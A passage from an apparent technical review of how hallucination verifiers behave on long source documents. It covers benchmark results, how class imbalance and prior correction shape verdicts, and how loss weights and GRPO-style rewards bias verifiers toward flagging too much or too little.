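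On RAGTruth's short sources, the new verifier had a token-level F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.616 for the larger LettuceDetect model. Much of that gap probably comes from encoder size, because the smaller LettuceDetect scored 0.563, according to the model card. On whole responses, the scores were close, at 0.77 for the new verifier and 0.79 for the larger LettuceDetect. The new verifier's clearest advantage over a large language model is speed, since it checks a 24,000-token input in 63 milliseconds.

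### Why LettuceDetect flagged so little

LettuceDetect's recall of 0.056 is odd. A verifier that has lost the evidence for sound claims should flag far too much, with high recall and poor precision, but LettuceDetect flagged almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that nearly all the tokens in its training data, RAGTruth, are supported, so predicting "supported" is safer when a token classifier is uncertain.

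However, the missing evidence doesn't seem to explain a drop this large. Cutting a 17,500-token document to 8,000 tokens removes a little over half of it. If LettuceDetect had worked normally on the rest, it should have caught about half as many errors as usual, but it caught only about a tenth as many as its rival.

A more mundane possibility is that the software cut off the answers, leaving LettuceDetect with nothing to label. The input consists of the source, then the question, then the answer, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which end the software cut. Only 17 of the 337 test examples (5%) fit within the limit. A verifier that caught every error in those 17 and none elsewhere would have a recall of about 0.05, very close to the actual figure. This could be a coincidence, since software can also shorten the source and leave the answer intact. But if the answers were missing, the test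 doesn't measure how a verifier behaves without evidence.

The two verifiers were also trained on different data. The new one was trained partly on 3,500 extra examples, some with deliberate errors written by a language model, much like the errors in the test. LettuceDetect was trained only on RAGTruth. Truncation is certainly a problem, but this test doesn't establish how large a problem it is. A cleaner experiment would run the 32,000-token verifier twice on the same answers, once with the full source and once with a shortened one.

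### Finding evidence that is there

One way to test whether a verifier can find evidence in a long source is to keep the evidence and the answer fixed and add text around the evidence. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) did this with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as companies' annual reports.

According to Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Beyond Binary Detection*, each example in the benchmark starts with a passage of about 500 tokens and a question about it. Llama-3.3-70B wrote one faithful and one hallucinated answer, and human experts checked a subset. Ji and colleagues then surrounded the passage with real text from the filing until the source had between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens. They placed the passage at the beginning, middle or end.

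This design most cleanly isolates the verifier's failure to find evidence that is present. All the evidence is in one passage, so the verifier doesn't have to combine distant parts of the filing. If the model's input limit is high enough, none of the filing is cut off either.

In *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a review on an accounting company's blog, Thrift (2026) reports that scores fell for all models as the sources grew longer, but he couldn't find the size of the drop. Position in the source also mattered, which he compares to language models' known tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Chen and colleagues cite a recent replication that didn't always find this tendency, so it may not be universal.

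Even on the original 500-token passages, without the extra text, Qwen-2.5-7B did only slightly better than chance. Qwen3-30B reached an F1 of 0.882 when it reasoned first, and a version that didn't reason reached 0.848. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, at 0.916, but it had also written the answers.

A more serious flaw in PHANTOM is that its hallucinated answers tend to be longer than its faithful ones. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. A verifier could therefore score well by labeling long answers as hallucinated, and adding 30,000 tokens to the source wouldn't lower its score. Ji and colleagues found that training open models on PHANTOM improved their scores, but some of that improvement may come from learning to rely on length.

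In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues found no effect of length. They had a model write new hallucinated answers to PHANTOM questions, confirmed 3,654 of them, and gave them to a verifier based on a language model. The verifier missed 19% to 24% of them in each quarter of the length range. But the prompt for a later version of the verifier includes the correct answer. If the earlier prompt did too, the verifier could have compared two short answers without searching the filing. I therefore put little weight on this result as evidence against PHANTOM's.

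### Newer models and sources of up to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026) tests verifiers on summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters. It has 200 test summaries each for sources of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and 100 each for 64,000 and 100,000. Half of the summaries at each length contain hallucinations. Some of these are natural mistakes by three language models, and others are errors that models inserted into human-written summaries. The verifier scores each summary from 0 to 5, and a score below 3 flags it as containing hallucinations.

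The table compares the shortest sources with the longest. "Caught" is the share of unsupported summaries that the verifier flagged, and "passed" is the share of supported ones that it accepted.

| Model | Caught, 16,000 | Caught, 100,000 | Passed, 16,000 | Passed, 100,000 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58% | 36% | 93% | 98% | 0.755 → 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 68% | 76% | 66% | 0.755 → 0.670 |
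| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 78% | 80% | 70% | 0.785 → 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 0.785 → 0.830 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 32% | 98% | 84% | 0.590 → 0.580 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 60% | 50% | 95% | 94% | 0.775 → 0.720 |

Longer sources make some verifiers more likely to approve a summary, but not all. DeepSeek-v3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identical balanced accuracy at both lengths, but their errors changed differently as the source grew. DeepSeek-v3 accepted more summaries and missed almost two thirds of the bad ones at 100,000 tokens. Claude missed a few more errors and also flagged more good summaries. GPT-5.2 caught as many errors as it did with the shorter source but flagged more good summaries.

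The score of DeepSeek-v4-flash, a newer model than DeepSeek-v3, didn't decline. The test has only 100 summaries at the greatest length, so small changes in score may be due to chance. Claude's 95% confidence interval at that length runs from 0.58 to 0.76, which includes its score at 16,000 tokens. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is harder to attribute to chance, since their intervals at 100,000 tokens don't overlap.

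Fine-tuning helped even at lengths the training data didn't cover. The training set contained only the 16,000- and 32,000-token sources, but at 100,000 tokens, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.72 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.48 to 0.76 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

Llama-3.1-8B failed more completely, never giving a valid score at 64,000 or 100,000 tokens because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given. *LongNovel* counts such replies as wrong, so a model can score below 0.5.

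These comparisons don't isolate the effect of source length. Each source length has its own set of summaries, and the target summary length rose from 900 words to 1,500. A verifier may miss an error because it has more text from a novel to search or a longer summary to check.

A second experiment on the same benchmark only moves the summary from after the novel, where the default prompt puts it, to before the novel. The evidence and the summary stay the same, so a change in score must come from how the model uses them. At 100,000 tokens, putting the summary first lowered Claude's balanced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.48, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some of Claude's drop may come from replies without a valid score, and the smallest Qwen model did better with the summary first. Still, some verifiers clearly fail to use evidence they have been given.

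Results for more recent models come mostly from a related task. In *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a figure that a long document doesn't contain. The models had to recognise that the figure was missing, much as a verifier has to recognise that the contract never mentions refunds. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, was right every time. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%. The best models can evidently tell when something is missing from a long text. Checking every claim in a 1,500-word summary is harder, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would verify one.

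### Evidence in several places

A verifier can find some errors in *LongNovel* only by comparing distant chapters. In one novel, a narrator kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. The summary attributes the kneeling to Su Qin, a character who appears several chapters later. Each part of the summary resembles something in the book, so a verifier has to keep track of who is speaking to notice the mistake.

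Errors in the order of events were among the hardest to catch. GPT-5.2 identified 36% of them, compared with 83% of numerical errors. One passage can be enough to refute a wrong number, while refuting an error in chronology usually requires at least two. The gap may arise because scattered evidence is harder to use, or because reasoning about time is difficult even within a single paragraph.

Checking a number can also require more than one passage. In a historical novel, an emperor sends 70,000 troops to one war and leads 40,000 to put down a rebellion elsewhere. A summary gave the second campaign 70,000 troops, and a DeepSeek-v4 model awarded it full marks. The source was only about 16,000 tokens long, well within the model's context limit.

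The best test of scattered evidence is the HotpotQA experiment in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, where joining the passages reduced false alarms even though the evidence stayed the same. But its texts are much shorter than a novel. *LongNovel* has no equivalent comparison, such as testing the same error with its two pieces of evidence side by side and then 50,000 tokens apart.

### Judging a long answer piece by piece

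Long documents often lead to long answers, which create further problems for verifiers. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven verifiers on about 6,500 examples, evenly split between faithful and hallucinated. Verifiers that check one sentence at a time did well on short examples and badly on summaries. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was 97% accurate on one set of single-sentence claims but 51% accurate on summaries of government reports. Patronus Lynx, which reads the whole context and answer together, was 75% accurate on the same claims and 94% accurate on the summaries.

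The sentence-by-sentence verifiers caught nearly all the bad summaries but also flagged many good ones. Emery and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the missing context around each sentence, but the rule that a summary fails if any of its sentences fails may explain as many of them. Under that rule, a verifier that wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences will flag about half of all sound seven-sentence summaries.

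*HalluMix*, however, is weak evidence about long sources. Its summarization sources average 439 tokens, less than a page of the contract. The hallucinated summaries are real summaries paired with unrelated documents, so a verifier that reads everything together can detect them from the topic alone. Emery and colleagues also added ten irrelevant chunks to the faithful examples and none to the hallucinated ones, so the two classes differ in more than whether the source supports the answer. They also work for Quotient AI, whose verifier ranked first overall.

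*LongNovel* supports the arithmetic explanation with much longer sources. In one experiment, the software split each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and checked each piece against a matching part of the novel. The model rechecked any failed piece against the whole novel, and a summary failed if any piece failed both checks. With this method, DeepSeek-v3 caught 92% of the bad summaries at 100,000 tokens, up from 36%, but passed only 8% of the good ones, down from 98%.

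Missing evidence can't explain those false alarms, because each one remained after a check against the full source. With 50 pieces, a false-alarm rate of 5% per piece would fail 92% of good summaries. GPT-5.2, which makes fewer mistakes on individual judgements, hardly changed, catching 82% of the bad summaries and passing 68% of the good ones.

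## Why an uneven class ratio pushes a verifier toward one label

Most of LettuceDetect's training data was labeled as supported, which may be part of the reason it flagged so little in long documents. Basic probability theory predicts that any classifier trained the usual way will lean toward the more common label in its training data, and it also shows when that lean is a mistake.

### How the ratio gets into the verdict

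Most verifiers that output a probability learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct label. Suppose a group of training claims look identical to the verifier, so it has to give them all the same probability *q* of being unsupported. If a fraction *r* of them really are unsupported, the average penalty is:

penalty = −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

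At the minimum the slope is zero, so r/q = (1 − r)/(1 − q), which holds only when q = r. The loss is therefore lowest when the verifier outputs the share of unsupported claims among training examples that look like this one.

That share depends on the evidence, but also on how many unsupported claims the dataset contains. Bayes' rule separates the two:

P(unsupported | evidence) / P(supported | evidence) = [P(evidence | unsupported) / P(evidence | supported)] × [P(unsupported) / P(supported)]

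"Evidence" means whatever the verifier extracts from the source and the claim. The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often this evidence occurs with unsupported claims than with supported ones. The last factor, the prior odds, is the class ratio of the training data.

Take the claim that the supplier refunds unused fees, and a contract that mentions fees but not refunds. Suppose that this pattern, a claim whose topic appears in the source without the crucial detail, occurs in 40% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones (the numbers are invented). The evidence then favours "unsupported" by 4 to 1. Here is what a verifier would learn from two training sets of 1,000 claims:

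| Training set | Unsupported, with the pattern | Supported, with the pattern | Probability of "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 supported, 500 unsupported | 200 | 50 | 200/250 = 0.80 |
| 900 supported, 100 unsupported | 40 | 90 | 40/130 = 4/13, about 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first verifier flags the refund claim and the second accepts it, although both check the same claim against the same contract. The second verifier flags a claim only if the evidence against it is stronger than 9 to 1.

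An uneven ratio can also push a verifier toward "unsupported". In PsiloQA, a question-answering corpus with marked spans, 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, according to *SHAM-Bench*. The prior odds of a hallucination are therefore 24 to 1, so a response is still 55% likely to be unsupported even when the evidence favours "supported" by 20 to 1. *SHAM-Bench* found that a model trained on PsiloQA flags too much, while one trained on RAGTruth's summaries flags too little.

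### When the verifier doesn't find the evidence

If the software cuts clause 14 out of the contract, the remaining text looks much the same whether or not the claim about 30 days is supported. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the posterior odds are close to the prior odds. A verifier trained on 90% supported claims therefore gives the claims about the 30 days and the refund each about a 10% probability of being unsupported. It accepts both, and would accept nearly any other claim about notice or refunds.

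A failed search is usually some evidence that a claim is baseless, though. Suppose the training set has 900 supported and 100 baseless claims, and the verifier finds the supporting passage for 95% of the supported ones. It never finds one for a baseless claim, so "nothing found" is 1/0.05 = 20 times as common among baseless claims. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives a 0.69 probability that the claim is baseless, and the verifier correctly flags the refund claim. If the sources are so long that it finds only 40% of the supporting passages, "nothing found" is only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as common among baseless claims, and the probability drops to 0.16. When the search succeeds less than about 89% of the time, the probability stays below 0.5 and this verifier accepts every claim.

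Longer sources should therefore strengthen the verifier's lean toward one label, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. It also assumes that the verifier was trained on sources of the same length. A verifier trained only on short sources would have learned that failing to find support is strong evidence of a hallucination, and might instead flag too many claims when the source is long. None of the long-document tests described above varied the class ratio of the training data, so they can't show whether length has this effect.

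Two experiments on other tasks are fairly close to this case. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave networks inputs that were increasingly unlike their training data. The predictions tended to drift toward the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the label frequencies in its training set. This happened across eight datasets, mostly of images but including one of text. It did not happen with inputs designed to fool the network. The internal signal from an unfamiliar input tended to shrink as it passed through the layers, leaving the network's fixed constants to determine the output.

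The second experiment suggests a refinement for verifiers built on large language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to questions were correct. Half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, one training set contained only correct answers and another only wrong ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model drifted toward "correct" and the second toward "wrong". The drift depended on the label mix among the examples the model couldn't work out, rather than the mix in the whole dataset. If the same holds for long documents, a balanced corpus could still teach a verifier to accept too many claims if most of the examples with hard-to-find evidence are supported. This is only an analogy, because not knowing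 a fact isn't quite the same as overlooking a clause.

### The ratio depends on what one counts

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each of which has a 3% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unsupported is:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

A corpus of such answers is 97% supported when counted by claim but close to balanced when counted by response. If errors were independent, 14% of responses would contain an unsupported claim at 5 claims per answer, and 78% would at 50 claims. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, because a model that misreads a clause may repeat the mistake in the next sentence. The gap between the claim-level and response-level rates is still large in real corpora, as the counts from RAGTruth and *BALTO* showed.

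The relevant prior is the class ratio among the units the verifier labels. A developer who trains a token classifier on a balanced set of responses may not notice that the prior odds for tokens are 1 to 17.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) uses a sample of RAGTruth answers in which 673 of 11,914 tokens are unsupported, which gives odds of about 1 to 17. The paper's detector has to distinguish the first token of an unsupported span from the tokens that continue it. Only 57 tokens are first tokens, so the odds for that label are 1 to 208. In the paper's PsiloQA data from the small model TinyLlama, 59% of tokens are unsupported but only 2.2% begin a span. The same annotated text therefore has a prior that favours "unsupported" in general but strongly disfavours "a span begins here".

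### Correcting for a known change in prevalence

Since the prior odds are a separate factor, someone who knows the prevalence in deployment can swap one prior for the other. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, both derive the rule. It is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

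corrected log-odds = verifier's log-odds − training log-odds + deployment log-odds

Take a verifier trained on responses of which 43% are unsupported, as in RAGTruth as a whole. A company uses it to check a model that hallucinates in only 14% of responses. The verifier gives one response a probability of 0.70:

- The verifier's log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.
- The training log-odds are ln(0.43/0.57) = −0.28.
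- The deployment log-odds are ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.82.

The corrected log-odds are 0.85 + 0.28 − 1.82 = −0.69, which is a probability of 0.33, so the verifier should pass the response it would have flagged without the correction.

Saerens and colleagues tested the rule on three medical datasets. They trained small networks on equal numbers of cases from each class, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of cases. The correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer, where the evidence was already strong.

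They also showed how to correct predictions when the new prevalence is unknown. The method starts with the training frequencies as its estimate of the prevalence, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. For diabetes, this gave an estimate of 24.8%, compared with the true 20%, and an accuracy of 76.3%.

The rule assumes that only the label frequencies have changed, so supported and unsupported claims must each look the same in deployment as they did in training. That is doubtful in the example, because a model that hallucinates less probably also makes subtler errors. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the assumption is weakest for rare classes, since a few training examples can't represent all the variety in the test data. Moving from short documents to long ones also breaks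 the assumption. If the verifier now misses half of the relevant clauses, the likelihood ratio has changed, and adjusting the prior can't correct for that.

The prior can vary from claim to claim. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) detects objects that a model mentions in an image caption but that aren't in the image. Such objects are rare early in a caption and more common later. The method trains one network on data balanced at each position, so that its odds *f*/(1 − *f*) estimate the likelihood ratio alone. A second, very simple network learns from the natural data how often objects are real, given their position and how often the caption repeats them. Multiplying the two networks' odds gives the final odds, which convert to a probability. A verifier of RAG answers could similarly set its prior by task type, since RAGTruth's data-to-text responses are more than twice as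 likely to contain a hallucination as its other responses.

### Resampling, weighting and moving the threshold

A developer with 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims can correct for the imbalance in three ways. The first is to balance the data by deleting 800 supported claims or using each unsupported claim nine times. The second is to multiply the training penalty by nine for unsupported claims. The third is to train on the data as they are and flag every claim whose predicted probability of being unsupported is above 0.10, instead of 0.50.

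In theory these come to the same thing. Evidence of 4 to 1 against a claim gives a probability of 0.80 after balanced training, which is above 0.50, and 0.31 after training on the original data, which is above 0.10. Elkan's theorem gives the exchange rate. To make a classifier with a threshold of p₀ behave as if its threshold were p*, multiply the number of supported examples by:

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

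With p₀ = 0.5 and p* = 0.1, the factor is 1/9, which reduces 900 supported claims to 100. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) shows that this is also the best rule for maximising balanced accuracy, because it picks the label under which the evidence is most likely, regardless of the prior.

In practice, the methods have different drawbacks. Deleting examples discards most of the annotations the developer paid for, and repeating examples gives the network more chances to memorise them. Weights can stop working because a large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly, and nine times a penalty of nearly zero is still nearly zero. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights faded as training went on, including for a BERT model that compared pairs of sentences.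 For hallucination detectors, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends weights to counter a bias toward low scores, but Liu and colleagues found that heavy weights led to over-flagging.

Moving the threshold requires no retraining and is easy to undo. Elkan recommends it, though his analysis covered Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, not neural networks. The method needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a verifier is overconfident and doubles all its log-odds. After training on 90% supported claims, evidence of 2 to 1 against a claim should give log-odds of −1.5 that the claim is unsupported, but this verifier outputs −3.0. Removing the prior adds 2.2, and the result is still negative, so the verifier accepts a claim that it should now flag. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating the probabilities first or tuning the size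 of the correction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network has learned can differ from the class counts, and estimates it from the network's own predictions.

Adjusting the threshold also can't correct a likelihood ratio that the verifier learned badly, which is a real risk with only 100 unsupported examples. More data would help, and balanced training might too if it gives the rare class more influence on what the network learns.

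Correcting for the class ratio twice is a mistake. If the training set is already balanced, evidence that favours "supported" by 4 to 1 gives a probability of 0.20 that the claim is unsupported, and a threshold of 0.10 would still flag it. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) added balanced sampling to a correction for class frequency on an image dataset. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4% on the rare classes but fell from 62.4% to 48.7% on the common ones.

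### When following the prior is right

The lean toward "supported" is often justified. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported, the refund pattern appears in 90 supported claims and 40 unsupported ones. Accepting all 130 produces 40 errors, while flagging them all produces 90. If the claims in deployment have the same class ratio, and a missed error is as harmful as a false alarm, then accepting is the best decision on that evidence. Rebalancing the training data would raise the number of mistakes on these claims from 40 to 90.

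The costs are seldom equal, however. If correct verdicts cost nothing, Elkan's formula for the best threshold becomes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A false alarm about the refund takes someone a few minutes to check against the contract, while a miss could cost the company the fees it was counting on. If the probability that the refund claim is unsupported is 4/13, flagging it is the better choice when a miss does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is surely true for most contracts.

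Even when both kinds of error are equally bad, the optimal verdict may be of little use. If a verifier can't find the relevant clause and has only the information that 90% of claims are supported, by this reasoning it should accept every claim. It will be right 90% of the time, but the customer's office could do as well by accepting every claim without a verifier. For such claims, "no evidence found" would be a more useful output than "supported".

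## Training experiments with uneven data and rewards

If the theory is right, a verifier should lean toward whichever label was more common in its training data. Researchers have found such leanings in both directions, though most of their experiments changed more than the class ratio. Some verifiers also lean toward "supported" after training on balanced data, because of how the training rewards them.

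### Two corpora with opposite ratios

*SHAM-Bench* combines nine test sets from six human-labelled datasets, with 6,461 examples in total. The examples include answers to questions, summaries, biographies and translations. The share of unsupported words ranges from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in a set of summaries by older models, so a verifier that flags about the same share of text in every set will do well on some sets and badly on others.

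Two of the verifiers in the comparison, LettuceDetect and a version of Llama-2-13B, were trained on RAGTruth, where fewer than half of the responses contain an error. The PsiloQA detector was trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of responses do. The table gives their average F1 scores for marking unsupported words.

| Test set | Unsupported words | PsiloQA detector | LettuceDetect | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
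| RAGTruth, summaries | 3% | 0.053 | 0.695 | 0.835 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 4% | 0.072 | 0.833 | 0.865 |
| Biographies | 23% | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.354 |
| Mu-SHROOM, questions | 33% | 0.556 | 0.463 | 0.435 |
| Summaries by older models | 47% | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.357 |

The PsiloQA detector's score of 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions means that it flagged something in at least nine out of ten clean answers. *SHAM-Bench* scores each answer separately and gives a verifier full marks for leaving a clean answer unmarked. Of the 875 answers in this set, 715 are clean, according to *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Theory predicts such over-flagging in a verifier that almost never saw a clean answer in training.

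Llama-2-13B had the opposite problem with the summaries by older models. Nearly half of the words in those summaries were unsupported, but the model's average recall was only 0.42. *SHAM-Bench* compared the share of text the model flagged in each summary with the shares in its training data, and found that the two were similar whatever the test set.

But LettuceDetect was trained on the same corpus and gave different results. Its recall on those summaries was 0.75, and *SHAM-Bench* describes it as flagging too much there. On Mu-SHROOM, its recall was 0.88 and its precision 0.37, compared with 0.92 and 0.46 for the PsiloQA detector. LettuceDetect was trained mostly on supported text and the PsiloQA detector mostly on flawed answers, yet by these figures LettuceDetect was hardly more conservative in what it flagged, so the class ratio can't be the whole explanation.

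Besides their ratios, the two corpora differ in how their responses were generated and labelled. The models used for RAGTruth were given the source, and people labelled their responses. The models used for PsiloQA answered questions about Wikipedia without being given a source, and GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with a reference answer and a retrieved passage. Mu-SHROOM also consists of answers to open questions, which may be why the PsiloQA detector did better there than the verifiers trained on RAGTruth. That detector also uses a smaller encoder than LettuceDetect.

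An unfamiliar format alone can make a verifier flag too much. AlignScore flagged too many sentences in descriptions based on structured records, probably because its training included no such records. The PsiloQA detector scored only 0.089 on the same task, possibly for the same reason.

Some models mark too many or too few passages as hallucinated even before anyone trains them for the task. When *SHAM-Bench* tested Qwen3-4B with only a prompt, the model marked so many sound passages that its average F1 on clean answers was 0.13. OLMo-3-7B rarely marked anything, and its average F1 on flawed answers was 0.28. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, these scores rose to 0.67 and 0.39. Because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has a bias, the finished verifier's bias doesn't come from the training corpus alone.

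### Loss weights and matched data

Liu and colleagues, who built the 32,000-token verifier, tried both correcting for the class ratio and changing it. They first compared training losses on RAGTruth, and ordinary cross-entropy gave the best F1. Weighting unsupported tokens heavily raised recall but sharply reduced precision, because the verifier marked many supported tokens as hallucinated.

This is what heavy weights should do. If training multiplies the penalty for unsupported tokens by *w*, the best output has *w* times the usual odds:

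weighted odds = w × r / (1 − r)

Here *r* is the share of unsupported tokens among those that look alike to the verifier. RAGTruth has about 17 supported tokens for each unsupported one, so full balancing requires a *w* of 17. For a group of tokens of which 20% are unsupported, the weighted odds are 17 × 0.25 = 4.25, which is a probability of 0.81. The verifier therefore flags them all and is wrong four times out of five. That may be acceptable when missing an unsupported token would do serious harm, but it's a poor choice when the goal is a high F1.

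Liu and colleagues had the same trouble with focal loss, which reduces the penalty on examples that the verifier already gets right:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here *p* is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 2, the first factor is 0.0025 for a token with *p* = 0.95 and 0.25 for one with *p* = 0.5, so the easy token adds very little to the loss. Most supported tokens are easy, and the factor is meant to stop them from dominating the training.

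Over-flagging is harder to explain with focal loss. The formula treats both labels alike, so it pulls probabilities toward 0.5 but not past it. If 10% of a group of similar tokens are unsupported, the output that minimizes focal loss is about 0.31 instead of 0.10, which is still below a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues may have added class weights, as people often do, or the network may not have reached the best output. They give no scores for these comparisons, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

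Liu and colleagues next added training data. Some question-answering datasets contain hallucinations in 89% to 100% of examples, compared with 43% in RAGTruth. Adding them made the verifier flag too much and lowered its F1. Adding data-to-text sets with a distribution closer to RAGTruth's improved F1. They concluded that matching the data to the intended use matters more than the amount of data.

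This result agrees with those for the PsiloQA detector but has the same weakness. The datasets with many hallucinations were adversarial or synthetic, and their answers may have read differently from RAGTruth's, so the extra data could have done harm through its style as well as its high share of hallucinations. Also, Liu and colleagues chose between these options on RAGTruth's validation set, which favours data that resemble RAGTruth.

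### A reward that favours an empty list

Reinforcement learning can bias a verifier toward one class even when the classes are equal in size. Su and colleagues used it to train RL4HS, a verifier that reasons about an answer and then lists the unsupported spans. If the answer has none, the correct output is an empty list.

The reward is the character-level F1 between the spans the model lists and those the annotators marked. On a clean answer, an empty list earns 1 and any flag earns 0. On a flawed answer, an empty list earns 0, and the model earns 1 only if it marks exactly the same characters as the annotators.

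The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model judge each answer several times, 16 in this case. It turns each reward *R* into an "advantage":

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model checks a clean answer about the contract four times and an answer that wrongly promises a refund four times. For each answer, it returns an empty list twice and flags something twice. On the flawed answer, one flag covers most of the refund sentence and earns a reward of 0.6, while the other marks "30 days" by mistake and earns nothing.

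| Attempt | Clean answer: reward | Clean answer: advantage | Flawed answer: reward | Flawed answer: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Flags some words | 0 | −1.00 | 0.6 | +1.73 |
| Flags other words | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average advantage across both answers is +0.21 for an empty list and −0.21 for a flag, so training pushes the model toward empty lists even though half of the answers are flawed.

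Su and colleagues blame the difficulty of placing spans exactly, since small errors can lose much of the reward. If both flags on the flawed answer earned the same reward, whether 0.6 or 0.1, the advantages would be −1 for the empty lists and +1 for the flags, and the two answers would cancel out. With this formula, the bias therefore comes from flags that vary in quality, not from low rewards as such. It is even worse if every attempt on a flawed answer earns 0, because all the advantages are then zero and the model learns nothing from that answer, while clean ones keep pushing it toward empty lists.

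Reducing the reward for a correct empty list does not help, because GRPO's normalization cancels the change. If a correct empty list gets 0.5 instead of 1, the rewards for the clean answer are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation also halve, so the advantages are still +1 and −1.

Su and colleagues therefore scale the advantage after the division. Their method, class-aware policy optimization (CAPO), multiplies the advantages for clean answers by 0.5, a value they chose on validation data. In the example, the average advantage of an empty list falls from +0.21 to −0.04, which almost removes the bias.

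The table compares the two methods on RAGTruth, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Scores are percentages and refer to spans.

| Task | Recall, GRPO | Recall, CAPO | F1, GRPO | F1, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Questions | 52.1 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| Data-to-text | 48.8 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Average | 47.3 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 55.9 |

Average precision fell from 64.9 to 62.9. By these averages, slightly less than half of the extra text that CAPO flagged was unsupported. The improvement in F1 is convincing only for data-to-text. F1 did not improve on summaries, and on questions the standard deviation of CAPO's F1 was 4.4 points, three times the gain.

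Su and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation, so that shrinking the reward for correct empty lists would have an effect. With the full reward, average recall was 45.8 and precision was 64.1. Halving the reward raised recall to 49.4 and lowered precision to 62.2, and cutting it to a tenth gave 52.3 and 53.6. The paper's text describes the opposite effect, but its numbers fit the theory. Half the reward gave an F1 of 54.7, slightly better than ordinary GRPO and 1.2 points below CAPO, so shrinking the reward can work when the division doesn't cancel the change.

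The class ratio doesn't explain the lean in these experiments, because Su and colleagues had already weighted the flawed answers so that both classes counted equally. Flawed answers are also most common in the training set for data-to-text, so the ratio should have led the verifier to flag more answers on that task, but GRPO needed the most correction there.

*SOPO* repeated the comparison with a different model, Qwen3-4B, and trained the GRPO and CAPO versions from the same starting point:

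| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

GRPO again made the verifier less likely to flag hallucinations, and CAPO again reversed most of that effect. But CAPO barely improved overall quality, with an average F1 over ten runs on the test set of 59.75, compared with 59.49 for GRPO. I think GRPO's bias against flagging is real, since two teams found it with different models, and that CAPO's gain in F1 is either small or specific to the model.

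### When a verifier collapses

Several teams found that an uneven ratio can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. They were training verifiers to judge solutions to reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics. Those verifiers don't check a source document, but they also choose between two verdicts.

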